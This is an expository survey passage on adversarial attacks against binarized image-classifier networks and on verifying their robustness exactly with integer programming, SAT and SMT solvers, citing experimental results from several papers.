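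Suppose the input is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and the perturbation budget is 0.05. Two hidden neurons output h₁ and h₂, each −1 or +1. The first output, h₁, is the sign of x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.6, and the second, h₂, is the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 0.3. These sums are 0.1 and 0.2, so both outputs are +1. The score is h₁ + h₂ = 2 for class A and −h₁ + h₂ = 0 for class B, so the network predicts A.

Each of the three inputs can change by up to 0.05, so each sum can change by up to 0.15. The first neuron's sum can be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.25, and the second's from 0.05 to 0.35. The second sum is always positive, so that neuron's output is always +1 and the solver can treat it as a constant.

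The first neuron can flip, which would raise B's lead over A, −2h₁, from −2 to +2. The solver lowers x₁ and x₃ by 0.05 and raises x₂ by 0.05, which gives (0.55, 0.45, 0.45). The first sum is now −0.05, and B wins 2 to 0. Any budget above 0.1/3, or about 0.033, is enough for this attack. At a budget of 0.03, the first neuron's sum can't fall below 0.01, so neither neuron can flip and the bounds alone prove the prediction is safe.

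### Why larger networks take so long

MILP solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets every 0-or-1 variable take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. The maximum of this linear relaxation is an upper bound on the true maximum. If this bound is zero or less, no attack exists. Otherwise the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, fixes it at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other, and repeats the process on both. A tighter relaxation reduces the number of branches the solver needs.

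Loose bounds L and U make the relaxation nearly useless. Suppose that, at the budget of 0.03, the solver used only the fact that every input lies between 0 and 1. The first neuron's sum could then be anywhere from −1.6 to 1.4. Its actual minimum is 0.01, so in the relaxation the constraint a ≤ 1.4h allows the 0-or-1 variable h to be as small as 0.01/1.4, or about 0.007. B's lead is 2 − 4h, so the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.97, while the true maximum is −2. One branch corrects the error here, but a network with hundreds of loosely bounded neurons may need an enormous number of branches.

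In the first hidden layer, the pixel values and the perturbation budget tightly bound each neuron's sum. In later layers, a neuron that adds 100 inputs of −1 or +1 can have a sum anywhere from −100 to 100 unless some of the earlier neurons are fixed, and a larger budget leaves fewer of them fixed.

Khalil and colleagues measured how solving time grows, using the commercial solver Gurobi on MNIST networks with two hidden layers. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, Gurobi solved every problem with 100 neurons per layer, taking 27 seconds on average. With 200 neurons per layer, the average was 777 seconds, about 29 times as long. At larger budgets, most runs hit the time limit.

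The paper states two time limits, three minutes for all methods and 1,800 seconds for the exact program. The 777-second average exceeds three minutes, so the 1,800-second limit must have applied. If that limit cut off some of the runs, the true growth is even steeper. Khalil and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to the weak linear relaxation, and perhaps also to Gurobi's search heuristics, which were not designed for neural networks.

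### IProp

For larger networks, Khalil and colleagues designed IProp (integer propagation). It replaces the single large integer program with a small one for each layer and works backwards from the scores to the pixels.

The target's lead depends only on the outputs hⱼ of the last hidden layer, here again −1 or +1:

lead = Σⱼ (w_target,j − w_prediction,j) · hⱼ

If a neuron has the same weight for both classes, its output doesn't matter. If the target's weight is +1 and the predicted class's weight is −1, the ideal output is +1, and in the reverse case it is −1. In the example above, the first neuron's ideal output is −1 and the second neuron doesn't matter. Usually no perturbation within the budget can make every neuron ideal, so IProp tries to change a few at a time. It starts from the unchanged image and repeats these steps:

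1. Take the neurons in the last hidden layer that already have their ideal output, and add S randomly chosen neurons that don't. The ideal outputs of all these neurons are the targets.
2. Find the outputs of the layer before that would achieve as many of the targets as possible. These outputs become the targets for that layer.
3. Repeat step 2 until the first hidden layer has targets.
4. Find a perturbation within the budget that achieves as many of those targets as possible.
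5. Run the perturbed image through the real network. If the target class's lead is better than before, keep the new perturbation. Otherwise keep the old one.

IProp stops when it reaches the time limit or a local optimum. The budget appears only in step 4, so the earlier steps can easily set targets that no allowed perturbation achieves. IProp reduces this risk partly through how it breaks ties in step 2. When several answers achieve the same number of targets, it chooses the one that changes the fewest of the layer's current outputs, since earlier layers are more likely to be able to produce a small change. It does this by adding to the program a penalty too small to outweigh even one target.

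The second feature is an adaptive step size, S, which starts at 5 percent of the layer's width, or five neurons in a layer of 100. S halves every five iterations if IProp finds nothing better. Large steps may require changes that the budget doesn't allow, while small ones make slow progress.

Each small program is still NP-hard, but the solver took only a few seconds per program in networks with 2 to 5 hidden layers and 100 to 500 neurons per layer. IProp gains this speed by fixing one layer's targets before checking whether the earlier layers can produce them, so it may miss adversarial examples that exist.

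### IProp against iterated FGSM

Khalil and colleagues compared IProp with an iterated version of FGSM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They used fully connected networks that had either two hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons each or three to five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The networks classified 90 to 95 percent of MNIST images and 80 to 90 percent of Fashion-MNIST images correctly. They ran both attacks on 100 test images from each set, always targeting the class with the second-highest score.

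On small networks with small perturbation budgets, IProp succeeded about as often as the exact program. It beat FGSM on nearly all the networks at the budgets tested, which included changes as small as 0.005, or about 1.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. FGSM improved little after the first 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later.

The exact program provides the strongest evidence that FGSM overstated the robustness of these networks. When it finished, it found the best possible perturbation, and Khalil and colleagues conclude that FGSM was often severely suboptimal. Transfer attacks had shown the same overstatement for other BNNs, but not how far an attack was from the optimum.

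Khalil and colleagues had FGSM maximize the difference between two scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, so a saturated softmax can't explain its failure in this experiment. The surrogate derivative is a more likely cause, though a poor step size or starting point could also have contributed. The surrogate was still of some use, because starting IProp from a perturbation that FGSM had found in five seconds could significantly raise IProp's success rate.

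### Repaired PGD against IProp

Khalil and colleagues argued that because a BNN is inherently discrete, an attack should search over its discrete outputs. Gupta and Ajanthan followed their protocol to compare IProp with PGD++, Gupta and Ajanthan's version of PGD with rescaled scores. The test used a fully binarized MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and 95 percent accuracy. PGD++ with the Jacobian rule flipped more predictions than IProp at every budget they compared.

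PGD++ did better than IProp on this network without a discrete search, using the surrogate derivative that IProp was designed to avoid. This suggests that discreteness was not the main obstacle to finding adversarial examples. The success of PGD++ on fully binarized CIFAR-10 networks is consistent with this.

The comparison doesn't show why PGD++ won. It includes neither ordinary PGD nor Khalil and colleagues' FGSM, so the contribution of rescaling is unknown. Rescaling fixes a problem with the softmax, but Khalil and colleagues' FGSM bypassed the softmax and still lost to IProp. The attacks' goals may also have differed. In its published form, PGD++ succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while Khalil and colleagues' IProp succeeds only if it predicts the runner-up class. If Gupta and Ajanthan kept that difference, any of nine classes counted as a success for PGD++, but only one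 did for IProp.

A network with five hidden layers is also hard for IProp, which has to solve four layer-to-layer programs before it reaches the pixels. Each program's solution can require outputs that the earlier layers can't produce. The fact that PGD++ beat IProp there doesn't mean it was close to the best possible attack.

The exact program would be a better benchmark. At a budget of 0.01, solving it for the network with two layers of 100 neurons takes 27 seconds on average, so researchers could count how many images are vulnerable and how many of those PGD++ misses. Neither paper reports this comparison. Discreteness may matter more at budgets this small, where only a few neurons can flip and a gradient attack has to find the right ones.

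Discreteness is a much greater obstacle to proving that a prediction is safe. PGD++ and IProp can't prove this. The exact program can, but it is slow because it needs 0-or-1 variables to be exact.

### Looking for any counterexample

Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, simplified the solver's task by searching for any allowed input that changes the prediction, rather than maximizing a lead. The solver can stop as soon as it finds such an input. If the search finishes without finding one, the prediction is safe. They also wrote linear constraints for ReLU and for taking a maximum, so the method covers partly binarized networks and all the rival classes at once.

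They tested it on MNIST with a limit of 120 seconds per image and compared it with a leading verifier for full-precision networks. The times below are in seconds and exclude runs that hit the limit. This happened only with the full-precision network, in at most 1.02 percent of cases. The last two columns are percentages.

| | Mean time | Longest time | Accuracy on unchanged images | Verified accuracy |
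|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized, budget 0.1 | 0.22 | 3.21 | 95.6 | 88.2 |
| Full precision, budget 0.1 | 5.47 | 28.12 | 98.2 | 94.3 |
| Binarized, budget 0.3 | 0.19 | 4.54 | 95.6 | 61.8 |
| Full precision, budget 0.3 | 7.12 | 41.33 | 98.2 | 80.7 |

Lazarus and Kochenderfer report a roughly tenfold speed-up, which matches the longest verification times, but the mean times differ by a factor of 25 to 37. However, the binarized network was less robust. At a budget of 0.3, verified accuracy was 34 percentage points below ordinary accuracy for the binarized network and 18 points below for the full-precision network. Bad gradients can't distort this comparison, since neither verifier depends on an attack's gradient.

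The verified accuracies are surprisingly high for what Lazarus and Kochenderfer call a very simple training setup, since FGSM alone fooled Galloway and colleagues' undefended full-precision network on most images at a budget of 0.3. They are probably high because Lazarus and Kochenderfer turned every grey pixel black or white before the first layer, and few MNIST pixels are close enough to the threshold for a perturbation to push them across it. The results are therefore little evidence of how robust BNNs are without this rounding.

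They also tested a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They report a roughly twentyfold speed-up, but this seems to compare a full-precision controller that satisfied the safety property, at 41.44 seconds, with a binarized one that violated it, at 2.37 seconds. A solver can stop early when it finds a violation. A binarized controller with 8-bit inputs did satisfy the property, and proving that took 5.73 seconds, about a sevenfold speed-up over the full-precision controller.

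### Tightening the relaxation

Other researchers have tried to tighten the linear relaxation so that the solver needs fewer branches. *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks* (Han and Gómez, 2021) derives the tightest linear constraints for one neuron in isolation. There are exponentially many, so a solver adds only the ones that its current fractional solution violates. *Neuron Pairs in Binarized Neural Networks Robustness Verification via Integer Linear Programming* (Lubczyk and Neto, 2024) extends the idea to pairs of neurons in the same layer. Its exact description of these pairs assumes that no weight is zero and that every threshold is zero, which excludes ternary weights and most networks with batch normalization.

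In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) report that the pair constraints gave a somewhat tighter relaxation than the single-neuron constraints. Their next clause seems to be missing a "not", but it apparently means that the tighter relaxation made little difference to solving the verification problem. In their own tests, the single-neuron constraints slowed verification down.

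Earlier work in this line solved a separate integer program for each rival class, so a digit classifier needed nine. In one of their method's two changes, Kim and Luedtke add a 0-or-1 variable for each rival class and let the solver choose which one to attack, so one program is enough.

The second change is to work forwards through the layers and rule out outputs that no allowed input can produce. The simplest case is a neuron that can't flip, like the second neuron in the worked example. The solver fixes its output and uses this to tighten the bounds in the next layer. It then looks for pairs of neurons that can't both have particular outputs. To test whether two neurons can both be on, it maximizes one neuron's sum while requiring the other to be on. If the first neuron still can't reach its threshold, the solver adds the constraint

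h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1

Suppose two neurons receive the same three inputs with opposite weights, so exactly one of them is on. In the relaxation, all three inputs can be zero, halfway between −1 and +1. Each neuron's variable can then be as high as 0.75, for a total of 1.5, which the new constraint rules out.

A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, each with four combinations of outputs, so testing all of them would take too long. Kim and Luedtke skip any combination they have already seen occur and stop after 100 failed tests in a row. Each test covers a single layer and needs no big-M constraints, so it is much easier to solve than the full problem.

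They tried the method on nine MNIST networks with 2 to 4 hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, using ten images per network and a one-hour limit per problem. Most of their tests set a budget for the sum of all pixel changes rather than for the largest single change. A budget of 7 would let an attacker turn seven black pixels white, or change all 784 pixels by about 0.009. The table shows the largest budget each method could verify, averaged over the ten images.

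| Hidden layers | Nine programs | One program | One program, fixed neurons | One program, fixed neurons and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200 | 1.60 | 5.45 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.55 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 7.35 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 2.34 | 3.88 |

Each row uses the same network, so the differences within a row come entirely from the verifier. The search counts a timeout as a failure, so every figure is a lower bound on the network's true robustness. The weakest method understates the largest network's robustness by a factor of at least six. Part of the gain from using one program instead of nine comes from the time limit, since each of the nine had only 400 seconds.

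Across 445 problems, the geometric mean run time was 212 seconds with the single program, 259 with the single-neuron constraints added, 41 with fixed neurons instead, and 25.5 with fixed neurons and pairs. The number of branches fell from about 9,200 to 7. The full method solved 431 problems within the hour, compared with 376 for the single program.

Kim and Luedtke also tested the network with layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons under the usual limit on the largest pixel change. The average verified budget was 0.018 with nine programs, 0.026 with the single program, and 0.032 (about 8 pixel steps) with the full method. Fixing neurons without the pair constraints didn't help, possibly because an attacker who can change every pixel can flip more neurons in the first layer.

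This proves that a BNN has some robustness, but only for ten images and at budgets well below the 0.1 to 0.3 common on MNIST. Kim and Luedtke didn't test a full-precision network, so the result doesn't show that binarization caused the robustness.

### A relaxation that isn't linear

Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, argue that linear relaxations are inherently weak for BNNs. They replace a = sign(b) with two conditions:

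a² = 1 and a · b ≥ 0

The first condition makes a either −1 or +1, and the second gives it the same sign as b. They then relax the resulting problem into a semidefinite program, which treats products of variables as new variables and requires the matrix of these products to have no negative eigenvalues. Adding constraints that are redundant in the original problem makes this relaxation much tighter. Its bounds were up to 55 percent more accurate than those of the linear relaxations that MILP solvers usually use.

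The method can prove that a prediction is safe, but because it doesn't branch, it may fail to decide. Yang and colleagues report average speed-ups of 4.5 times when the budget limits the largest pixel change and 11.4 times when it limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. For some severe attacks, the speed-up was more than 50 times.

They also point out that MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can compromise the branching, especially when the big-M constants are large. The solvers' "exact" answers are therefore correct only up to a numerical tolerance.

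## Exact verification of small binarized networks

The signals inside a fully binarized network are bits, so a researcher who also rounds the input pixels can state a robustness question entirely in true-or-false variables. A solver for the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), which looks for values that make a logical formula true, can then answer the question exactly. Like an integer programming solver, it needs no gradient, but it also avoids numerical tolerances.

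### From neurons to clauses

A SAT solver takes its formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or", so it is true when at least one of them is true. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

For a robustness question, the clauses require that the input stays within the perturbation budget, that every neuron computes its output correctly, and that the network predicts a wrong class. A satisfying assignment therefore contains the pixels of an adversarial example. If the solver proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

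Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, turned each neuron into a counting constraint. If k of a neuron's n inputs agree with their weights, the weighted sum is 2k − n, so a neuron that fires when its sum is at least C fires when

k ≥ (C + n)/2

Since k is a whole number, rounding up the right-hand side does not change the condition. Batch normalization only affects C and, if its learned scale is negative, the direction of the inequality. An input agrees with a weight of +1 when it is true and with a weight of −1 when it is false, so the neuron counts how many of its inputs are true after negating those with a weight of −1.

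Take a neuron that fires when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 1. Here (C + n)/2 is 2, so the neuron fires when at least two of "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" are true. Call these a, b and c, and call the output y. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", six clauses describe the neuron completely:

- ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ y
- ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ y
- ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ y
- a ∨ b ∨ ¬y
- a ∨ c ∨ ¬y
- b ∨ c ∨ ¬y

The top three force y to be true when any two inputs are true, and the bottom three force it to be false when any two are false.

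Suppose that a, b and c all start out true, and that an attacker who wants y to be false may change one of them. At least two inputs must then stay true, which adds the clauses a ∨ b, a ∨ c and b ∨ c, and the attacker's goal adds ¬y. With y false, the top three clauses allow at most one true input. If a is true, b and c must be false, which violates b ∨ c. If a is false, b and c must both be true, which violates ¬b ∨ ¬c. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and the neuron is safe from this attack.

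If the attacker may change two inputs, only one has to stay true, and the single clause a ∨ b ∨ c replaces the three added ones. The solver can now set a to true and b and c to false. This assignment makes y false, so it is an adversarial example.

Listing combinations like this is hopeless for larger neurons. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, it would take about 10²⁹ clauses just to say that any 50 true inputs make the neuron fire. Narodytska and colleagues instead use a sequential counter, which adds a helper variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i inputs are true:

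r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (input i and r(i − 1, j − 1))

The same neuron then needs about 5,000 helper variables. Comparing the scores of two classes gives another counting constraint, because weights that are the same for both classes cancel out.

### Early SAT verifiers

Narodytska and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons on MNIST and two harder versions, one with rotated digits and one with pieces of black-and-white pictures behind the digits. They rounded every pixel to one bit before the first hidden layer. Accuracy was 95.7 percent on plain MNIST, 71 percent on the rotated digits and 70 percent with picture backgrounds.

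Even for networks this small, the formula for one image had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. The researchers split the network after its first hidden block to speed up the search. The solver picks a pattern of outputs that the first block can produce within the budget, and checks whether the remaining layers could misclassify it. If not, the solver looks for a few bits of the pattern that already rule out an error, and excludes every pattern that shares those bits. It stops when it finds an adversarial example or runs out of patterns.

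The experiments used 200 correctly classified images from each dataset, with a limit of 300 seconds per image and pixel changes of up to 1, 3 or 5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table shows how many of the 200 images with picture backgrounds the split search broke, proved safe or left undecided. This is the only dataset for which the paper gives safe counts.

| Budget | Breakable | Proved safe | Undecided |
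|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 53 | 138 | 9 |
| 3 steps | 98 | 21 | 81 |
| 5 steps | 112 | 4 | 84 |

At 5 steps, or about 0.02 of the full range, at least 56 percent of the images were breakable and only 2 percent were provably safe. The paper describes no adversarial training, so this poor result comes from a direct test of whether binarization alone protects a network.

Robustness may have been even lower on plain MNIST, since Narodytska and colleagues found the images with picture backgrounds the hardest of the three sets to perturb. On plain MNIST, the SAT solver could settle 180 images at a perturbation budget of 1 and 191 at a budget of 5. This rise suggests that most of its answers were adversarial examples, because a larger budget makes adversarial examples easier to find and robustness harder to prove.

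This seems to conflict with the result of Lazarus and Kochenderfer, who used integer programs to prove a binarized MNIST network robust on 88 percent of images at a budget of 0.1. Both studies rounded the pixels to one bit, but Narodytska and colleagues did so after a batch normalization layer, so their threshold depends on the training data. If the threshold lies just above black, changing a background pixel by a single step can flip its bit. This might explain the conflict, but neither paper tests it.

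Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, independently translated BNNs into SAT problems using tools engineers use to check computer chips. They represented the network as a circuit and attached a second circuit that outputs 1 only if the network does something undesirable. A SAT solver then searched for an input that makes the second circuit output 1.

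Their main improvement was to share counting between neurons. If two neurons have the same weights on 40 of their inputs, the circuit can count those 40 once and use the result twice. Finding the best way to share is a hard problem, so they used a greedy search. Sharing roughly halved the solving time in most cases, though one proof took 41 minutes instead of 31.

Cheng and colleagues analyzed larger networks than Narodytska and colleagues, with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 2,352 input bits for traffic signs. The solver took just under ten minutes per question with shared counting and ran out of memory without it. However, they checked whether any input at all could give two classes high scores at once, such as a sign that looks like both a stop sign and a priority road sign. For an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, such an input existed at 60 percent of the maximum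 score but not at 90 percent. The input didn't have to be close to a real image, so these results don't measure robustness within a perturbation budget.

### Partly binarized networks

Many practical BNNs keep some real-valued layers, which are hard to express in pure SAT. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) handles these layers by extending Marabou, a verifier for ordinary networks that combines logic with linear arithmetic. Marabou searches for values that satisfy all the linear parts of the network, then corrects any sign neuron whose output doesn't match the sign of its input sum. If repeated corrections don't resolve the mismatches, it picks a neuron and tries each of its two possible outputs separately.

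The choice of neuron matters a great deal. If a neuron's sum can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, Amir and colleagues compute

p = (u + l)/(u − l)

and prefer neurons in early layers for which p is close to zero. A range from −10 to 10 gives p = 0 and two cases of similar difficulty. A range from −10 to 1 gives p = −0.82, and one of the cases will probably be much easier than the other, which wastes processors that work in parallel. This rule let Marabou answer 458 of 500 questions about a small MNIST network, compared with 218 when it split the range of the inputs instead.

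That network had six binary blocks with 220 neurons in total and an accuracy of 90 percent. The results are hard to use as evidence of robustness because the text doesn't include how many of the 458 images were safe. Also, half of the budgets were between 1 and 15, although the paper gives pixel values a range of 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 1 lets an attacker replace the whole image.

Amir and colleagues' other test is more informative. They verified a small XNOR-Net, with three filters in one convolutional layer and two in the next, on Fashion-MNIST clothing images. They tested 50 correctly classified images at each of six perturbation budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, allowing two hours per image. Of the 300 images, 65 had adversarial examples, 138 were proved safe and 97 were undecided. Marabou took 9 seconds on average to prove an image safe but 22 minutes to find an adversarial example,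 so many of the undecided images may also have adversarial examples.

At a perturbation budget of 0.3, Marabou proved 20 of the 50 images safe and found adversarial examples for 7. The network therefore had some robustness to large changes, and the paper mentions no adversarial training. But the network's accuracy was only 71 percent, and there was no full-precision version for comparison, so binarization may not be the reason for the robustness.

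### A solver that counts

Jia and Rinard's system, EEV, improved both the solver and the networks. Modern SAT solvers guess a variable's value, derive everything that follows, and turn each contradiction into a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses behind it. A sequential counter slows this down because the solver has to work through thousands of helper variables to draw a conclusion about a single neuron.

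Jia and Rinard modified the solver MiniSat to handle counting constraints directly. For each neuron, the solver tracks how many inputs are already assigned true and how many false. Suppose a neuron outputs true when at most b of its n inputs are true. As soon as b + 1 inputs are true, the solver can set the output to false, and as soon as n − b are false, it can set the output to true. It can also infer inputs from the output. If the output must be true and b inputs are already true, all the others must be false.

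They compared the modified solver with three others on the same networks. For one large MNIST network, it took 0.66 seconds per image on average, while the best competitor took 34 seconds and the original MiniSat took 226. Measured by mean solving time, it was between 1.35 and about 5,100 times as fast as the other solvers, depending on the network and the solver.

### Where the zeros are

A weight of zero removes an input from a neuron's count, so sparse networks should be easier to verify. The usual way to get zeros is to ternarize the stored weights with a threshold. Jia and Rinard found that this puts most of the zeros in the fully connected layers and leaves the convolutional layers dense. A convolutional layer reuses each weight at every position in the image, so a single nonzero weight there appears in many counting constraints.

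Their alternative, BinMask, trains a separate mask value M for each stored weight W:

weight = sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1)/2

If the mask value M is negative, the weight is zero, and otherwise it is the sign of W. Training gradually shrinks the positive mask values, so more weights become zero while the remaining ones can still change sign. The resulting network is also ternary, but the weights that are zero differ from those in an ordinary ternary network.

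Jia and Rinard tested both methods on a small MNIST network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They used 40 test images, a budget of 0.1 and a limit of one hour per image.

| | Zeros from a threshold | Zeros from a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights in each layer | 16, 40, 84 and 36 percent | 91, 90, 83 and 92 percent |
| Zero weights overall | 81 percent | 84 percent |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 97.59 percent | 97.35 percent |
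| Mean solving time | 756 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Median solving time | 4.3 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

The mean times differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, but 15 percent of the runs on the threshold network hit the time limit, and those runs account for about 540 seconds of its 756-second mean. The medians differ by a factor of about 2,000, which better describes the difference for a typical image.

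On a larger network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, the mask made no difference. Both versions took over 40 minutes per image on average, with about 70 percent of the runs timing out. Jia and Rinard attribute this to large counting bounds, which averaged 115 to 119. They therefore added a penalty for each neuron's bound b during training:

η · max(b − 5, 0)

where η sets the strength of the penalty. A small bound helps partly because the solver reaches it sooner. It also makes the neuron more predictable. If a neuron has 20 independent inputs that are each true half the time, at most ten of them are true in 59 percent of cases, but at most three are true in only 0.13 percent. A neuron with the lower bound almost always gives the same output.

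For the large MNIST network, trained against attacks and tested at a budget of 0.3, the penalty cut the average bound from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005. Ordinary accuracy fell from 98.9 to 96.3 percent for this network and from 53.9 to 35.2 percent for the corresponding CIFAR-10 network.

Jia and Rinard also report that EEV was 338 to 2,441 times faster than exact verification of full-precision networks with the same layout, including the time to set up each problem. They took the full-precision times from an earlier paper rather than running both verifiers on one machine, but a hardware difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

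These speeds apply to networks designed for the solver. Most of their weights are zero and, in the large networks, many neurons rarely change their output. Dense BNNs like those Galloway and colleagues attacked have neither property, so proving a sparse network robust doesn't show that a dense one is. None of these verifiers has handled anything close to an ImageNet classifier.

### Exact results without adversarial training

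The supplement to Jia and Rinard's paper includes twelve networks that had no adversarial training, which provide the most direct test of the original claim. The table shows percentages. The last two columns are based on 40 test images, with a limit of one hour per image. Undecided images count as unproved, so the true robustness can be as high as the sum of those two columns.

| | Accuracy on unchanged images | Proved safe | Undecided |
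|---|---|---|---|
| *MNIST* | | | |
| Small, threshold zeros | 97.6 | 0 | 15 |
| Small, mask zeros | 97.4 | 52 | 0 |
| Large, threshold zeros | 99.1 | 0 | 68 |
| Large, threshold zeros, bound penalty | 95.6 | 0 | 20 |
| Large, mask zeros | 98.9 | 2 | 70 |
| Large, mask zeros, bound penalty | 96.9 | 70 | 0 |
| *CIFAR-10* | | | |
| Small, threshold zeros | 54.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Small, mask zeros | 55.2 | 0 | 0 |
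| Large, mask zeros | 67.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Large, mask zeros, bound penalty | 63.2 | 0 | 0 |

(The table leaves out a large CIFAR-10 network with threshold zeros, which had no proofs and 20 percent undecided, and a large MNIST network with a stronger penalty, which had 2 percent proved safe and 5 percent undecided.)

The perturbation budgets for the small networks were 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't state the budgets for the large networks, but they were presumably the same.

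The CIFAR-10 results contradict the original claim. For three of the four networks in the table, the solver reached an answer for every image and found none robust. With none out of 40, the true share of robust images is unlikely to be above about 7 percent. The perturbation budget was only a quarter of the 8/255 common in attack studies. The solver took an average of 3 milliseconds per image on the small network with mask zeros. The lack of robustness agrees with the results of Gupta and Ajanthan, whose repaired gradient attack left almost no accuracy on fully binarized CIFAR-10 networks.

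Rounding the pixels didn't help either. Jia and Rinard rounded CIFAR-10 inputs to levels about 16 steps apart on the 0-to-255 scale. If the pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 2 steps can push only about a quarter of them to another level. But those pixels jump by about 16 steps, so rounding can turn a small perturbation into a larger one. Lin and colleagues observed the same effect inside networks.

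On MNIST, two of the networks had substantial real robustness at a budget of 0.1. Some of it probably comes from the input rounding, which is much coarser there. The rounding levels are 0.61 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and Jia and Rinard chose this spacing to be slightly more than twice their largest budget. A black pixel has to rise by about 0.3 before it rounds to a different value, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can't change the rounded background.

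Input rounding can't explain why the small network with mask zeros was at least 37 points more robust than the one with threshold zeros. The first layer, where each filter covers 16 pixels, probably matters. With 16 percent of the weights at zero, an attacker can use about 13 of those pixels to shift a neuron's sum, but with 91 percent at zero, only one or two. This supports the earlier argument that zero weights can improve robustness, although the comparison rests on one trained network of each kind.

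The penalty may have made the large MNIST network more robust, or just easier to verify. Verification proved 2 percent of images safe without the penalty and 70 percent with it. But without the penalty another 70 percent were undecided, so that network's robustness could be anywhere from 2 to 72 percent.

The small sample adds uncertainty. One adversarially trained network had a verified accuracy of 52 percent on 40 images but 66 percent on the full test set. There is also no full-precision network without adversarial training to compare with. The MNIST proofs therefore show that some sparse binarized networks are robust, but they don't show that these networks are more robust than ordinary ones.

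### Counting adversarial inputs

A yes-or-no verifier returns the same result for a network with one adversarial input near an image as for a network with thousands. If an image has 100 black-or-white pixels and an attacker may flip up to three, there are 166,751 possible inputs, and the verifier returns "not robust" if the network misclassifies even one of them.

In 2019, Baluta and colleagues counted adversarial inputs in binarized networks, and they applied the same approach to fairness and to hidden triggers planted in a network. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a faster counter and tested it on the 960 robustness questions from that work. They argue that any trained network can be expected to have adversarial inputs, so finding one isn't very informative. The benchmark results fit this view, since only 125 of the 960 questions had no adversarial input.

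Listing every solution of a formula would take too long, so the counter estimates the number. It adds random constraints, each requiring an odd or an even number of true values among a random set of variables. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. Once a few are left, the solver lists them, and the counter doubles their number once for each added constraint. If five solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 5 × 2¹⁰, or 5,120. With the settings Yang, Tan and colleagues used, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80 percent of the time.

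The count helps judge how often random input errors would cause a misclassification. It is less useful for judging deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs only one adversarial input and can search for it. If only one of 166,751 inputs were adversarial, the network would almost never fail by chance, but an attacker could still find that input with a SAT solver.

### Proofs that another program can check

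Anyone can check an adversarial example by running it through the network, but when an exact verifier reports that none exists, users have to trust that its code is correct. Jia and Rinard's solver produces no proof that another program could check, though the other solvers in their comparisons found the same verified accuracies.

Yang, Tan and colleagues therefore made their solver record each step of its reasoning. A separate program checks every step, and that program has a machine-checked proof of correctness that extends down to its machine code. Like EEV, the solver and the checker handle counting constraints directly, which keeps the proofs short.

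Yang, Tan and colleagues discovered a bug in the solver when they ran benchmarks through the checker. When a neuron's output was false, the solver reversed the signs of the neuron's inputs but failed to update the lists that track them, so it drew wrong conclusions about the neuron. The researchers say the bug was hard to detect through conventional testing.

They then tested the solver on the 125 questions with no adversarial input. It solved each one within 500 seconds, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. The strongest competing solver, RoundingSat, solved 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 within the time limit. The counter gave fully checked results for 86 percent of the counting questions, compared with 4 percent for an earlier counter that worked on ordinary clauses. The check covers the counter's reasoning but not its random choices, so a checked count is still an estimate.

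### Why some questions stay hard

Better solvers are unlikely to make every network easy to verify. Cheng and colleagues proved that deciding whether a BNN can behave in a specified undesirable way is NP-complete. It is quick to check whether a given input causes the behavior, but no known method can quickly find such an input in every case.

Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, give a simple construction that shows why. With true as +1 and false as −1, a neuron that computes

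sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2)

outputs −1 only if all three inputs are false, so it acts as an "or". A neuron that adds m inputs and subtracts m − 1 outputs +1 only if all of them are true, so it acts as an "and". Using one "or" neuron per clause and a single "and" neuron at the end, one can build a small BNN that represents any SAT formula. A method that verified every BNN quickly would therefore also solve every SAT problem quickly.

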